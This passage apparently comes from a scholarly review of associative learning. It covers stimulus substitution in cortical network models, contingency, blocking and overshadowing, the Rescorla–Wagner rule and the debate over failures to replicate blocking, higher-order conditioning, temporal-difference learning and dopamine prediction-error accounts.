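Vafidis and Rangel (2025), in *Stimulus-to-stimulus learning in RNNs with cortical inductive biases*, simulated how substitution could develop in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. They used a recurrent neural network (RNN), in which neurons send signals back to one another. Each neuron helps represent many different events, as neurons in the cortex do. Because no set of neurons is reserved for food, a cue can stand in for food only by making every neuron in the network fire at the rate that food would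 produce.

The simulated neurons imitate large cells in the fifth layer of the cortex, which receive signals in two separate compartments. Signals about the event arrive at the cell body. Signals about the cue, along with those from other neurons in the network, arrive on distant branches called dendrites. Training leaves the connections at the cell body alone and adjusts those on the dendrites:

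change in weight = *η* × (actual firing rate − rate predicted from the dendrites) × incoming signal

Early in training, the event largely determines the neuron's actual firing rate. Suppose food makes the neuron fire 20 times per second, while the metronome's signals to the dendrites predict a rate of 5. The actual rate is 15 higher than predicted, so the connections the metronome just activated become stronger. If the dendrites predict more firing than occurs, those connections weaken. The connections stop changing once the prediction matches the actual rate.

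All the quantities in the rule are available at the connection itself except the learning rate *η*, which depends on a surprise signal that reaches the whole network. The difference in brackets resembles the error in the delta rule, but here each neuron has its own error. The network therefore learns a pattern of firing that identifies the event, not just a number for its value. Vafidis and Rangel also tried Hebbian rules, which strengthen connections between neurons that are active together. These failed in the general case because joint activity alone doesn't give a neuron a target firing rate.

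Vafidis and Rangel trained the network on 16 pairs of cue and event in random order. After 500 trials, or about 32 per pair, each cue alone reproduced its event's pattern accurately. With only two pairs, about five presentations of each were enough. The number of trials needed was proportional to the number of pairs raised to the power 1.70, so doubling the pairs multiplied the trials by about 3.2. They attribute this growth to interference, in which learning one pair partly undoes what the network has learned about the others. In a preprint of the same title, Vafidis and Rangel (2024) had described the growth as exponential, which would have meant far more trials for large numbers of pairs.

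Vafidis and Rangel simulated all these firing rates, but they cite other researchers' recordings from animals. In those recordings, cortical neurons' responses to a cue became more like their responses to the event, and this change correlated with how well the animals learned. Vafidis and Rangel also cite experimental support for a closely related learning rule. The recordings show that something like substitution can happen in real neurons, but other rules might produce the same change.

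The effects of long training are hard to explain with this model. Under its rule, the connections stop changing once the cue produces the same firing as the event, so a cue should revive the event at least as well after 112 pairings as after 16. In Holland's rats, however, the heavily trained cue no longer provoked the reactions to a taste.

### When each kind of learning guides behaviour

Rats with damage to the basolateral amygdala, a region deep in the brain, learn to visit the food cup at a cue as well as other rats do. But when experimenters devalue the food, these rats keep visiting as before. If the damage comes after the rats have learned about a single cue and food, devaluation reduces their visits, as it does in undamaged rats. The region thus seems necessary for learning to connect the cue with the food. Without it, rats apparently learn to respond directly to the cue.

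In healthy animals, the answer depends partly on which response the experimenter measures. After a food is devalued, rats stop making the mouth movements that go with a pleasant taste, but only partly reduce their visits to the food cup. Holland found in 2004 that a cue for a devalued food still made rats work harder at the action that had earned it. The same cue can therefore trigger some responses that depend on the food's current value and others that persist after the food is devalued.

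The effect of long training is less clear. *Habits in Pavlovian learning* (2026) gave rats flavoured drinks containing sucrose or maltodextrin, another carbohydrate. After shorter training, rats drank less of a flavour if they had just had their fill of the nutrient paired with it. Rats with twice as much exposure kept their preference, as response-based learning predicts. But Holland's rats still adjusted their response after 160 pairings. Differences in procedure may explain the disagreement, since a flavour that an animal swallows with the nutrient is a different kind of cue from a sound that comes before food.

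Continued responding after devaluation does not prove that learning was response-based, either. Dayan and Berridge suggest that long training may blur the representation of the event, so that a cue for one food comes to signal something more like tasty food in general. A rat tired of sucrose may still want tasty food, and so keep responding to the cue.

The evidence that a cue calls up the event itself is strongest when the cue has directly preceded a distinctive event a moderate number of times and the measured response is a reaction to the event's taste. Dayan and Berridge add that a change in bodily need may alter a cue's attraction more readily than a learned aversion does, because the aversion competes with older associations with the same food. It is more plausible that a cue calls up a response when the cue acquired its effect through another cue, and perhaps after very long training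 with some kinds of cue.

When a cue calls up the event itself, an animal can adjust to a change in the event's value before meeting the event again. This does not make the cue any more useful. The salt-depleted rats nibbled a metal lever that had no salt on it and had never produced any when pressed.

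## Why does one cue become the sign and another not?

A rat that hears a tone before a shock is also standing on a metal grid in a small box, with a steady noise in the background. All of these are present when the shock comes, and the rat could come to fear any of them. Two sets of experiments in the late 1960s showed that a cue can occur with an event many times and still gain almost no effect. This contradicted early theories of conditioning, which assumed that a stimulus only had to occur close to the event to gain its effect.

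### Adding shocks without the tone

One way to test the early theories is to keep the number of tone–shock pairings the same and add shocks at other times. Rescorla (1968) did this in *Probability of Shock in the Presence and Absence of CS* with 24 rats that had learned to press a lever for food. He covered the lever and gave the rats five daily sessions, each with twelve two-minute tones. The three groups differed only in the shocks they received.

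| Group | Average shocks per session during the tone | Average shocks per session at other times | Fear of the tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shocks only during the tone | 2.4 | 0 | Strong |
| Same number during the tone, plus others | 2.4 | 9.6 | Little or none |
| Same total as the first group, at random | about 0.5 | about 1.9 | Little or none |

To measure fear, Rescorla gave the lever back and sounded the tone, now without shocks, while the rats were pressing for food. A frightened rat presses less, and the suppression ratio expresses this as a number:

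suppression ratio = *d* / (*d* + *b*)

Here *d* is the rate of pressing during the tone and *b* is the rate in a comparable period just before it. A rat that presses equally fast in both periods scores 0.5, and one that stops completely during the tone scores 0. The tone sharply reduced pressing in the first group and hardly affected it in the other two. The second group had as many tone–shock pairings as the first, and the third had as many shocks, so neither the number of pairings nor the number of shocks can explain the fear.

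In a second experiment, Rescorla gave ten groups of eight rats different chances of shock in each two-minute period with and without the tone. The rats feared the tone more if shock was more likely during it, and less if shock was more likely without it. When the two chances were equal, they showed little or no fear. One group, with a 0.1 chance of shock during the tone and none otherwise, had about 6 pairings of tone and shock over the whole of training. Another group, with a 0.4 chance at all times, had about 24 pairings but feared the tone considerably less.

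Rescorla considered whether shocks given when the tone was off had merely drawn the rats' attention to other things. The rats might then have learned about the tone but not attended to it in the test. Inattention would not explain his earlier finding in dogs, though. When shocks came only in the absence of the tone, the tone later reduced the dogs' fear, because they had learned that it signalled a period without shock.

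### Blocking and overshadowing

Contingency does not distinguish between two cues that always come together. If a noise and a light start at the same moment, and a shock always follows them and never comes otherwise, both cues have a contingency of 1. Kamin (1967), in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, used the same kind of fear test as Rescorla to show that an animal's earlier learning then makes a difference. One group of rats first received the noise paired with shock. Then this group and a control group received the noise and light together, followed by shock. When Kamin presented the light alone, the control rats showed strong fear, but the rats trained earlier with the noise showed only weak fear. Both groups had experienced the same number of light–shock pairings, but earlier learning about the noise had blocked learning about the light.

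*The elusive nature of the blocking effect* (Maes, Boddez and colleagues, 2016) points out that this is a poor control group. It received no shocks in the first phase, so shock was newer to it in the second, which alone might have strengthened its fear. Some later researchers gave the control group shocks without any signal, but this too can raise responding to the tested cue. In a better design, the control group first receives shocks after a different cue, such as a buzzer. Both groups then have the same experience of shock, but only one has learned that the noise predicts it.

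Overshadowing needs no earlier training. The experimenter trains two cues together and then tests one alone. A control group receives the same number of pairings of the tested cue with the event, but without the other cue. If the control group responds more strongly, the other cue has overshadowed the tested one. Pavlov had already described this effect. The noise may well have overshadowed the light in both of Kamin's groups, since neither group received the light alone before shock. Blocking is the further reduction in responding to the light in the group already trained with the noise.

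### The Rescorla–Wagner rule

Kamin suggested that animals learn about an event only when it surprises them. In 1972, Rescorla and Allan Wagner expressed this idea as a rule for what happens to each cue on each trial:

change in *Vᵢ* = *aᵢ* × (*λ* − Σ*V*)

*Vᵢ* is the associative strength of cue *i*, or how strongly it predicts the event. The learning rate *aᵢ* is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for more salient cues. The outcome *λ* (lambda) is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not, although a stronger event can have a higher value. Σ*V* is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present on that trial, and is the animal's prediction. The difference in brackets is the prediction error. The same error applies to every cue present, and the strengths of absent cues do not change.

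To see how this produces blocking, let the outcome be 1 and the learning rate 0.2 for both cue A and cue B. On the first trial with A alone, the prediction is 0, so the error is 1 and A gains 0.2. On the second trial, the error is 0.8, so A gains 0.16 and reaches a strength of 0.36. Each trial removes a fifth of the remaining error, so after ten trials the error is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, and A's strength is about 0.89.

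Now A and B appear together before the event. The prediction is already 0.89, so B gains only 0.2 × 0.11, or about 0.02, on the first trial. A gains the same amount, and the two keep splitting the remaining error equally. After ten trials the error is almost gone, and B has about 0.05. In a group trained only on the pair, the error starts at 1, so both cues gain 0.2 on the first trial and 0.12 on the second. After ten trials each has about 0.50.

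Overshadowing follows if the learning rates are unequal. Suppose A is a loud noise with a rate of 0.4 and B is a dim light with a rate of 0.1. On each joint trial, A gets four-fifths of the gain and B gets one-fifth. After ten trials, A has about 0.80 and B about 0.20. If B alone had preceded the event ten times, it would have reached 0.65.

| Training | Strength of A | Strength of B |
|---|---|---|
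| Ten trials with A, then ten with A and B (rates equal) | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Ten trials with A and B (rates equal) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ten trials with A and B (A more salient) | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Ten trials with B alone (B less salient) | – | 0.65 |

These calculations do not depend on which cue is more closely connected to the event. If B caused the shock and A merely accompanied it, a rat that met A first would still learn almost nothing about B as long as the two always came together. The rat could correct this if one cue sometimes appeared without the other. If A also occurred alone without a shock, it would lose strength on those trials. The two cues together would then predict too little, and B would gain strength on the trials with both. Eventually B would approach 1 and A would approach 0. The outcome would be the same if B sometimes came before the shock without A. B would gain strength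 on those trials, the two cues together would then predict too much, and A would lose strength.

The rule also explains Rescorla's contingency experiments if we treat the box as a cue that is always present. Let *p* be the chance of shock in a two-minute period with the tone and *q* the chance in a period without it. When there is no tone, the box is the only cue, and its strength settles at *q*, where the average error is zero. When the tone is on, the box and tone together settle at *p*. The tone is therefore left with

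*V*(tone) = *p* − *q*

which is the contingency. This holds after long training, and if a shock and its absence change the strengths at the same rate. Where both chances were 0.4, the tone ends up with no strength at all, because the box already predicts every shock that the tone might have predicted. If shocks come only without the tone, its strength is negative, which fits the dogs that the tone made less afraid.

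The rule has a stranger consequence when two cues that have each reached a strength of 1 separately are first presented together. Their combined prediction is 2, so if the event is no bigger than before, the error is −1. Both cues then lose strength, although the event has followed them on every trial. With equal learning rates, they settle at about 0.50 each. Rescorla reported such a loss, now known as overexpectation, in 1970. Soto, in *Contemporary associative learning theory predicts failures to obtain blocking*, includes it among the effects that models of this kind predicted before they were observed. It is therefore stronger evidence for the rule than blocking, which the rule was designed to explain.

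### The same rule in a simple network

As Rescorla noted, the Rescorla–Wagner rule matches the delta rule, which changes each weight by *η*(*t* − *y*)*xᵢ*. The delta rule becomes the Rescorla–Wagner rule, with a learning rate of *η*, when the correct answer *t* is the outcome *λ*, the output *y* is the summed strength of the cues, and *xᵢ* is 1 for a cue that is present and 0 for one that is absent.

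Unequal salience corresponds to inputs of unequal size. Suppose *η* is 0.1, cue A is an input of 2 and cue B is an input of 1. A's weight changes by 0.1 × 2 times the error. A's contribution to the output is its weight times its input, so it changes by 0.4 times the error, while B's changes by 0.1 times the error, the same rates as in the overshadowing example. A feature can therefore dominate a simple network's output just because its input values are larger.

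Cues can compete even when a network learns a whole pattern of firing for each event rather than a single number. In Vafidis and Rangel's simulated cortex, which learns this way, cues block and overshadow each other, and contingency affects learning.

### What the rule leaves out

In the full version of the Rescorla–Wagner rule, the learning rate is the product of two numbers, one for the cue and one for the event, so a cue with a high number should be learned faster whatever the event. If a taste is a better signal for illness than a noise is, it should also be a better signal for shock.

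John Garcia and Robert Koelling found in 1966 that this is wrong. In Rescorla's summary, internal distress was easier to associate with a taste than with a combination of sound and light, but pain from outside the body was easier to associate with the sound and light. The rule cannot produce this reversal if it gives each cue and each event a single number, whatever those numbers are. It could do so with a separate rate for every pair of cue and event, but researchers would then have to measure each rate before they could predict which cue would become the sign.

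Psychologists call this readiness to learn some pairings preparedness. Jozefowiez (2014), in *The Many Faces of Pavlovian Conditioning*, attributes it to the problems animals face in nature. The taste and appearance of food best predict poisoning, and sights and sounds best predict a predator. An animal that searches among the most likely causes will find the right one sooner. The best interval between cue and event also varies, from milliseconds when a rabbit learns to blink before a puff of air to hours when an animal learns to avoid a taste. The rule treats a whole trial as one moment, so it cannot represent this difference.

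Jozefowiez concludes that evolution probably produced several learning mechanisms. They would all respond to the number of pairings, timing and contingency because any good predictor must, just as fish and dolphins have similar shapes because both must move through water. His argument rests on what evolution is likely to have done, but he also cites evidence from the brain. Learning about rewards relies heavily on dopamine neurons, learning about threats on the amygdala, and learning to blink on the cerebellum, although the first two systems overlap. If he is right, the rule may describe only what these mechanisms have in common.

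#### Attention to the cue

Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, each cue has a fixed learning rate, and blocking happens because an event the animal already expects produces little new learning. Pearce and Hall (1980) distinguished such theories from those in which the cue itself loses effectiveness. In Nicholas Mackintosh's 1975 theory, an animal pays more attention to the cue that best predicts the event and less to cues that add nothing to the prediction. Pearce and Hall proposed almost the reverse, that an animal attends most to cues with uncertain consequences and stops attending to a cue once it can predict what follows.

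In both attention theories, the animal pays less attention to a blocked cue only after that cue has appeared at least once with the cue that blocks it. Before then, the animal cannot have learned that the new cue is redundant or that what follows it is unsurprising. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, by contrast, the animal learns little about the new cue even on its first trial.

Jones and Haselgrove (2013), in *Blocking and Associability Change*, directly tested whether rats stop attending to a blocked cue. After blocking training, the rats had to solve a new problem. One part depended on the blocked cue, and for the other they could use the cue that had blocked it. If the rats had stopped attending to the blocked cue, the first part should have been harder. To the experimenters' surprise, the rats solved it more readily. Two further experiments suggested that the difference came from how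 often the rats had met each cue. The blocking cue had appeared in both phases of training, so the rats may have attended less to it because it was familiar.

#### Cues learned as wholes

Adding the strengths of separate cues also fails when a combination means something different from its parts. In an experiment by Rescorla, some pigeons received food after a red key and after a striped key, but not after a key that was half red and half striped. Others received food only after the combined key. Both groups learned to respond differently to the combination and its parts. For the first group, red and stripes would each need a strength of 1 but a sum of 0, which is impossible.

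The usual solution is to treat the combination as an additional cue. If the red-and-striped whole has a strength of −2, the sum is 0 and the rule can solve the problem. John Pearce instead proposed that animals learn about the whole pattern and respond to other patterns according to how similar they are to it. On his account, what a rat has learned about A carries over only partly to A and B together, so the event is still somewhat surprising when B first appears, and blocking is weaker than the Rescorla–Wagner rule implies.

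#### Learning that does not show

A rat that shows no fear of a blocked light may still have learned that the light precedes shock. *Blocking as a retrieval failure* tested this in rats, measuring fear by the interruption of their licking. Pairing a tone with shock blocked fear of a light that was later presented together with the tone. But blocking was weaker when the experimenters presented the shock, the light or the chamber again between training and testing. If the light had gained almost no strength, as in the calculation above, these reminders would have had almost no association to revive.

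Rats' earlier experience with other cues also matters. Beckers, Miller and colleagues argued in *Reasoning Rats* (2006) that blocking depends on the kind of inference a person might make about causes. If the effects of two causes add up, a shock that is no stronger after A and B together than after A alone means that B contributes nothing. If the effects don't add up, B might still cause a shock by itself. Blocking was weaker in rats that had first learned, with other cues, that a combination could have less effect than the sum of its parts. The Rescorla–Wagner rule adds up the cues in the same way whatever the animal has learned about combinations.

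### How dependable is blocking?

Textbooks treat blocking as a standard result, and researchers have reported it in animals from snails to humans. Maes and colleagues wanted to produce it reliably for further research, but failed to find a significant effect in fifteen experiments with mice and rats. They used shock and food, followed published procedures closely, and gave the control group the same early experience of shock or food with a different cue.

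In the last experiment, Maes and colleagues exactly repeated an earlier successful one, using 60 rats and a plan they had registered in advance. The rats in the blocking group received 150 pairings of a sound with food, followed by 50 of the same sound and a light with food. The control group began with a different sound. When the light came on alone, neither group went to the food tray more than before. Maes and colleagues then paired the light alone with food ten times, and both groups began to visit the tray while the light was on. The rats could evidently learn about the light, so Maes and colleagues concluded that the sound had overshadowed it equally in both groups.

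They combined the fifteen experiments in a Bayes factor, which compares how probable the results are if an effect exists with how probable they are if it does not. The factor was 0.13, so the results were nearly eight times as probable if blocking does not exist as if it does. But when they added eleven blocking effects from earlier studies that members of the group had worked on, the factor rose above 100 in favour of blocking. They concluded that blocking is real but harder to obtain than the literature suggests. They attributed this discrepancy partly to poor control groups and to failures that researchers may not have published.

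Soto replied in 2017 that most of the failures were unsurprising. In ten of the fifteen experiments, the two cues presented together were both sounds. According to several newer theories, animals are more likely to treat similar cues as a single whole, which weakens blocking. In three other experiments, the control animals hardly responded to the tested cue, so blocking could not have lowered responding much further. In the remaining two, which used mice, a light had to block a tone, and Soto suggested that tones might be more salient than lights for mice. He also cited *The effect of the amount of blocking cue training on blocking* (Sanderson, Jones and Austen, 2016), in which a light blocked a sound in mice only if training with the light continued well after the mice had learned to respond to it.

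In *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative*, Maes, Krypotos and colleagues answered that other researchers had often found blocking with two sounds. The theories Soto cited predict a complete absence of blocking only if animals treat the sounds as a whole to an extreme degree, and none specifies in advance when this will happen. Two of his three models also predict weak responses to the tested cue in both groups, but the animals in most of the experiments responded strongly. Soto acknowledged that he knew of no direct test of whether blocking is weaker between cues of the same sense. Maes and colleagues knew of none in rodents, and the bee studies they cite suggest that sharing a sense makes little difference.

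Maes and colleagues also calculated that each of the ten experiments with two sounds had at least a 70 per cent chance of detecting blocking. If so, the chance of missing it in all ten was less than one in ten thousand. But they based these estimates on the size of the effect in published studies. If researchers have tended to publish only their successes, as Maes and colleagues suspect, then those studies exaggerate how strong blocking usually is, and the ten experiments were less likely to detect it than calculated. That would make the failures less surprising.

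Soto cites contingency effects, overshadowing and overexpectation as further evidence, beyond blocking, that cues share a prediction error. However, Schmidt and De Houwer (2019) note that in experiments on rats' licking, overshadowing diminishes with extended training, whereas the Rescorla–Wagner rule predicts that it should grow. In the example with unequal rates, the dim light stays at about 0.20 however long it accompanies the noise, but continues to rise towards 1 if it comes alone. The evidence for contingency is firmer, as Rescorla reports that researchers have repeatedly found the basic effect in a variety of conditioning procedures.

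## How does a cue gain force from another cue?

In the contingency and blocking experiments, every cue that came to provoke a response had accompanied food or shock. A cue can also gain its effect from another cue, without ever occurring with the event. *Understanding Associative Learning Through Higher-Order Conditioning* (Gostolupce, Lay and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of someone who avoids parks after a dog bit them somewhere else. Knowing that parks have dogs and that dogs can bite is enough to make the park alarming.

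### Second-order conditioning

In second-order conditioning, an animal first learns that one cue signals an event. The experimenter then pairs a new cue with the trained cue, without the event, and later tests the new cue alone. Pavlov's dogs salivated at a light that had accompanied food, and then at a tone that had accompanied the light but never food. Honey and Dwyer (2021) note in *Higher-Order Conditioning* that Pavlov described most of these second-order reflexes as "very weak".

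An animal might respond to the new cue for other reasons. Training with food or shock may have made it react to any stimulus, or it may confuse the new cue with the trained one. *SSCC TD*, a paper on computer models of conditioning, describes a 1975 experiment on rats in which Holland and Rescorla controlled for both possibilities. One group received a light paired with food pellets, then a click paired with the light. A second group also received the light paired with food, but then received the click and the light separately. A third group received the light and food separately, then the click paired with the light. If the rats responded only because they confused the click with the light, the second group should have responded to the click as much as the first. If pairing the click with any light were enough, the third group should have done so too. Holland and Rescorla still found second-order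 conditioning with these controls.

Rats can acquire second-order fear after only four pairings of the new cue with the feared one. Gostolupce and colleagues cite experiments with food that used 40 pairings in rats and 100 in pigeons. More pairings can weaken the effect, because the event the old cue predicts never follows them and the animal can learn that the new cue signals its absence. In one experiment on rats' licking, this opposite learning was already stronger than the second-order learning after 20 simultaneous pairings, and after 100 the new cue had become a signal that the event would not come.

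One second-order cue can also block learning about another. In *How common is a common error term?*, pigeons learned that a red key light signalled food, and then that a click or a diffuse light signalled the red key. The experimenters next presented a white key light together with the click or diffuse light, and followed both with the red key. These pigeons were slower to learn to respond to the white key than pigeons for which the click or diffuse light had not previously signalled the red key.

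### Sensory preconditioning

Sensory preconditioning reverses the order of training. The experimenter first pairs two neutral cues, then pairs one of them with an event and tests the other. W. J. Brogden, who coined the term in 1939, gave dogs a bell and a light together 200 times. He then paired one of these cues with a shock to a foreleg until the dogs lifted the leg at the cue alone. The other cue now made them lift it too. Control dogs that had skipped the first stage hardly responded to the untrained cue, so the shock training alone did not explain the result.

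Neither cue provoked leg-lifting during the first stage, so the dogs could not have transferred that response from one to the other. They must have learned something about the cues themselves. One explanation is that the bell reminds the dog of the light, which in turn reminds it of the shock. Alternatively, the light may remind the dog of the absent bell during shock training, so that the dog links the bell directly to the shock. Holland's rats came to dislike a food that was absent when they became ill, which shows that animals can learn about something a cue has only reminded them of.

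Sensory preconditioning works better when the two neutral cues come at the same time than when one follows the other. Gostolupce and colleagues suggest that the animal associates the sensory features of simultaneous cues with each other, whereas with successive cues it learns that one predicts the other.

### Conditioned reinforcement

A trained cue can also reward an action, an effect called conditioned reinforcement. Jane Taylor and Trevor Robbins tested this in 1984 with thirsty rats that had learned to associate a light with water. They stopped giving water and put two new levers in the chamber, one that turned on the light and one that did nothing. The rats favoured the lever that turned on the light. Amphetamine injected into the nucleus accumbens, a region where many dopamine neurons release dopamine, strengthened this preference.

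The second lever controls for excitement, since a rat that is merely more active should press both levers more. But rats may press a lever just to turn on a light, so a full test of whether the light's connection with water mattered also needs rats for which the two were unrelated.

A cue can remain rewarding after the event it signals has lost its value. John Parkinson and colleagues reported in 2005 that rats still learned to press a lever for a food cue after the experimenters had devalued the food.

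### Does the second cue depend on the first?

If a second-order cue works by calling up a memory of the trained cue, extinguishing the trained cue should remove the second-order cue's effect. Rizley and Rescorla tested this in 1972 with rats and shock. After sensory preconditioning, extinguishing the cue that had preceded shock also reduced fear of the other cue. After second-order conditioning, the rats still feared the second-order cue, which had never preceded shock, even though they no longer feared the trained cue. Gostolupce and colleagues treat this experiment as the first evidence that rats learn different things from the two procedures.

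Later experiments with food and with taste aversions also found that second-order responses persisted, but an experiment with pigeons had a different result. Rashotte and colleagues paired a white key light with grain, then a blue key light with the white one. When they extinguished pecking at the white light, the birds also pecked less at the blue one, so the blue light's effect depended on whether the white light still signaled grain.

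The pigeons' two cues were both key lights, whereas Rizley and Rescorla had used a light and a tone. In 1981, Nairne and Rescorla used a diffuse sound as the trained cue for pigeons, and the second-order response survived extinction of the sound. Timing also matters. When Rescorla presented the two cues at the same time in 1982, the second-order response fell after he extinguished the trained cue.

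| Procedure | Response to the other cue after extinction of the trained cue |
|---|---|
| Second-order fear, light and tone in sequence | Persists |
| Second-order conditioning, two key lights in sequence | Falls |
| Second-order conditioning, key light and diffuse sound | Persists |
| Second-order conditioning, cues at the same time | Falls |
| Sensory preconditioning with shock | Falls |

The last row has an exception. Honey and Dwyer cite a 1996 experiment by Ward-Robinson and Hall in which the sensory preconditioning effect persisted after extinction.

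#### What the link leads to

Where the response persists, the second-order cue must have a link that bypasses the trained cue. This link does not seem to lead to a representation of the event, because devaluing the food did not reduce the second-order response in Holland and Rescorla's rats. The second-order cue also does not simply take over the response to the trained cue. Holland paired a sound with either a light or another sound that signalled food. In both groups, the new sound mainly made the rats jerk their heads, as they do at sounds, rather than rear, as they do at lights.

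Gostolupce and colleagues conclude that the second-order cue is probably linked to the emotional or motivational state that the event produces. Honey and Dwyer describe an experiment by Stanhope (1992) that fits this view. Hungry and thirsty pigeons pecked a key that signalled food harder than one that signalled water. They also learned to peck two second-order keys, one for each of the first two keys, but pecked both with equal force. But the state cannot be just a general feeling that something good is coming, because other experiments have linked second-order cues to specific motivational aspects of food and water.

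A single cue can have both kinds of link. In rats trained with a sound that preceded a light signalling food, extinguishing the response to the light abolished rearing at the sound but left head jerks and visits to the food cup intact. This suggests that the rats had reared because the sound called up a memory of the light, while the other responses apparently did not depend on that memory.

When an empty interval separates the trained cue from the event, animals respond less to that cue, but Honey and Dwyer describe stronger responses to its partner in both second-order conditioning and sensory preconditioning. This is difficult to explain whether the partner works through a chain or has its own link to the event, because either way responses to it should also weaken. Honey and Dwyer suggest that a recalled cue resembles the fading memory of a cue more than the cue itself. Training with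 an interval links the event to this faded memory, which is closer to what the partner later calls up.

A second-order cue with its own link can keep acting as a proxy after the evidence for it is gone. An animal may learn that the trained cue has become harmless and still flee from the cue that used to precede it.

### Temporal-difference learning

The Rescorla–Wagner rule cannot explain second-order conditioning, because no event occurs when the new cue appears with the trained one. Temporal-difference learning, a method from computer science, instead updates each cue towards the value of what follows it, which may be the event or just another cue:

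new *V*(now) = old *V*(now) + *α*[*r* + *γV*(next) − old *V*(now)]

*V* is the amount of future reward the animal expects, *r* is any reward that arrives at this step, and *α* is the learning rate. The discount factor *γ* (gamma), between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The quantity in square brackets is the temporal-difference error.

Suppose a light is followed by a tone and then by food worth 1, with a learning rate of 0.5 and no discounting (*γ* = 1). Both cues start with a value of 0, and on each trial the light's value is updated before the tone's.

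| After trial | Light | Tone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

On the first trial, the light's value stays at 0 because the tone that follows it still has a value of 0. On the second trial, the tone's value is 0.5, so the light's value moves halfway there, from 0 to 0.25. On the third, the tone's value is 0.75, so the light's value again moves halfway there, from 0.25 to 0.5.

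Suppose the tone now sounds without food until its value falls to almost 0. The light keeps its value of 0.5, because nothing has followed the light that could change that value. The light's value falls, to about 0.25, only when the tone follows the light again. This matches the lasting fear in Rizley and Rescorla's rats, but it does not explain why pigeons stopped pecking the blue key after learning that the white one no longer led to grain.

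In *The serial blocking effect*, one group of rats received a chain like this, with two cues in succession and then shock. Another group had the first cue, an empty interval and then shock. After the first day of training, the rats feared the first cue more if the second cue filled the interval. A third group, which had both cues together before the interval, showed less fear, so adding a second cue was not enough by itself.

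Standard second-order trials end without the event, so the prediction is different. In an example where nothing follows the tone, the tone starts with a value of 1 from earlier training and the light starts at 0.

| After trial | Light | Tone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |

The light gains value and then loses it, just as animals' responses to a second-order cue weaken with further pairings. But in this version the light's value can never fall below 0, so the light can't become a signal that food will not come. If trials with the tone and food alternated with these trials, the tone and the light would both stay valuable. Gostolupce and colleagues report that animals trained this way can instead learn that the second-order cue signals the event's absence.

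Sensory preconditioning is harder for the rule to explain, because when neither cue has any value and no reward arrives, the error is 0 and the rule changes nothing. An animal that learned only values would have no record that the bell and the light had occurred together.

### Dopamine as a prediction error

In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded the activity of dopamine neurons in monkeys. An unexpected drop of juice made the neurons fire in a short burst. Once a monkey had learned that a cue preceded the juice, the neurons fired the burst after the cue instead of after the juice. If the juice did not arrive, the neurons fired less than usual at the time it was due. Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued in 1997 that these neurons signal the temporal-difference error.

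The formula gives this pattern if the juice is worth 1 and the monkey has fully learned that the cue predicts it. The cue comes at an unpredictable time, so expected reward jumps from about 0 to 1 and the error is about 1. When the juice arrives as expected, the error is 0. If there is no juice, the error is −1. Starkweather and Uchida, in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Errors*, call the match between the recordings and the theory exceptional.

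*The Dopamine Prediction Error* (Nasser, Calu and colleagues, 2017) describes the standard interpretation, in which the reward's value transfers to the cue and makes it attractive. Because the cue itself now produces an error signal, it could train whatever comes before it, which would explain second-order conditioning and conditioned reinforcement.

Some evidence suggests that dopamine errors concern more than value. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, researchers activated rats' dopamine neurons during learning, both with and without reward. The rats associated the cues that preceded the activation with whatever came next, even when that was another cue with no value. The preceding cues did not gain value themselves, as they should have if the activity represented extra reward.

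In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) measured dopamine release in rats during sensory preconditioning. The amount released corresponded to errors in predicting neutral cues as well as reward. Such an error signal could operate during the first stage of Brogden's procedure, when an error about value would be zero.

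### Looking back from reward to cause

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, rejected the reward-prediction-error account altogether for the dopamine they measured. They proposed that an animal waits until something important happens and then looks back in memory for what preceded it. Rewards are rarer than sights and sounds, so this should take less work than predicting what will follow every stimulus. The animal then converts what it has learned into a prediction with Bayes' rule:

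P(reward | cue) = P(cue | reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

P(cue | reward) is the share of rewards that the cue preceded. Suppose a tone sounds 100 times in an hour and sugar comes 10 times. If the animal looks back and finds a tone before every reward, this share is 1. Multiplying it by 10/100, the ratio of rewards to tones, gives a 10 per cent chance that a tone will be followed by sugar.

In this model, a cue can also gain force from another cue. Food is important from birth, but a tone becomes important once the animal identifies it as a cause of food. The animal then looks for the cause of the tone, so a light that regularly precedes the tone can become important too. Jeong and colleagues propose that dopamine indicates which events are important enough for the animal to look for their causes.

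They tested the two accounts in mice by measuring dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens. In the simplest experiment, mice that had never received sugar solution in an experiment got drops of it at random times, on average every 12 seconds. A prediction error should be largest at the start and shrink as the mice learn to expect sugar in that place. Instead, the dopamine response to sugar grew, even though the mice licked eagerly from the first drop. The response was also larger after a longer wait, although an early reward should be more surprising.

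Other experiments used a tone that signalled sugar three seconds later. The dopamine response to the tone appeared long before the mice began to lick in anticipation. It also remained after extinction, when the mice had stopped licking at the tone. The retrospective account explains why it remained: the share of rewards that the tone preceded can change only when a reward comes, and none come during extinction. In the formula, P(reward) falls to 0, so the mouse stops expecting sugar but keeps its memory of what used to precede it.

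Jeong and colleagues kept giving sugar after every tone but added unannounced sugar between tones. The dopamine response to the tone declined faster than it did in extinction. This would contradict a prediction-error model that covers only the time between tone and sugar. But a model that also assigns value to the interval between trials can predict a decline, and the main published reply uses such a model.

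### Replies and later tests

In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) gave mice extra rewards between the usual pairings of cue and reward. Licking and the dopamine response to the original cue both declined when the extra rewards came without warning, but neither changed when another cue preceded them. The usual measure of contingency should fall in both cases. Because the original cue also precedes a smaller share of all rewards in both cases, the result is harder to explain if animals learn by looking back from rewards to cues.

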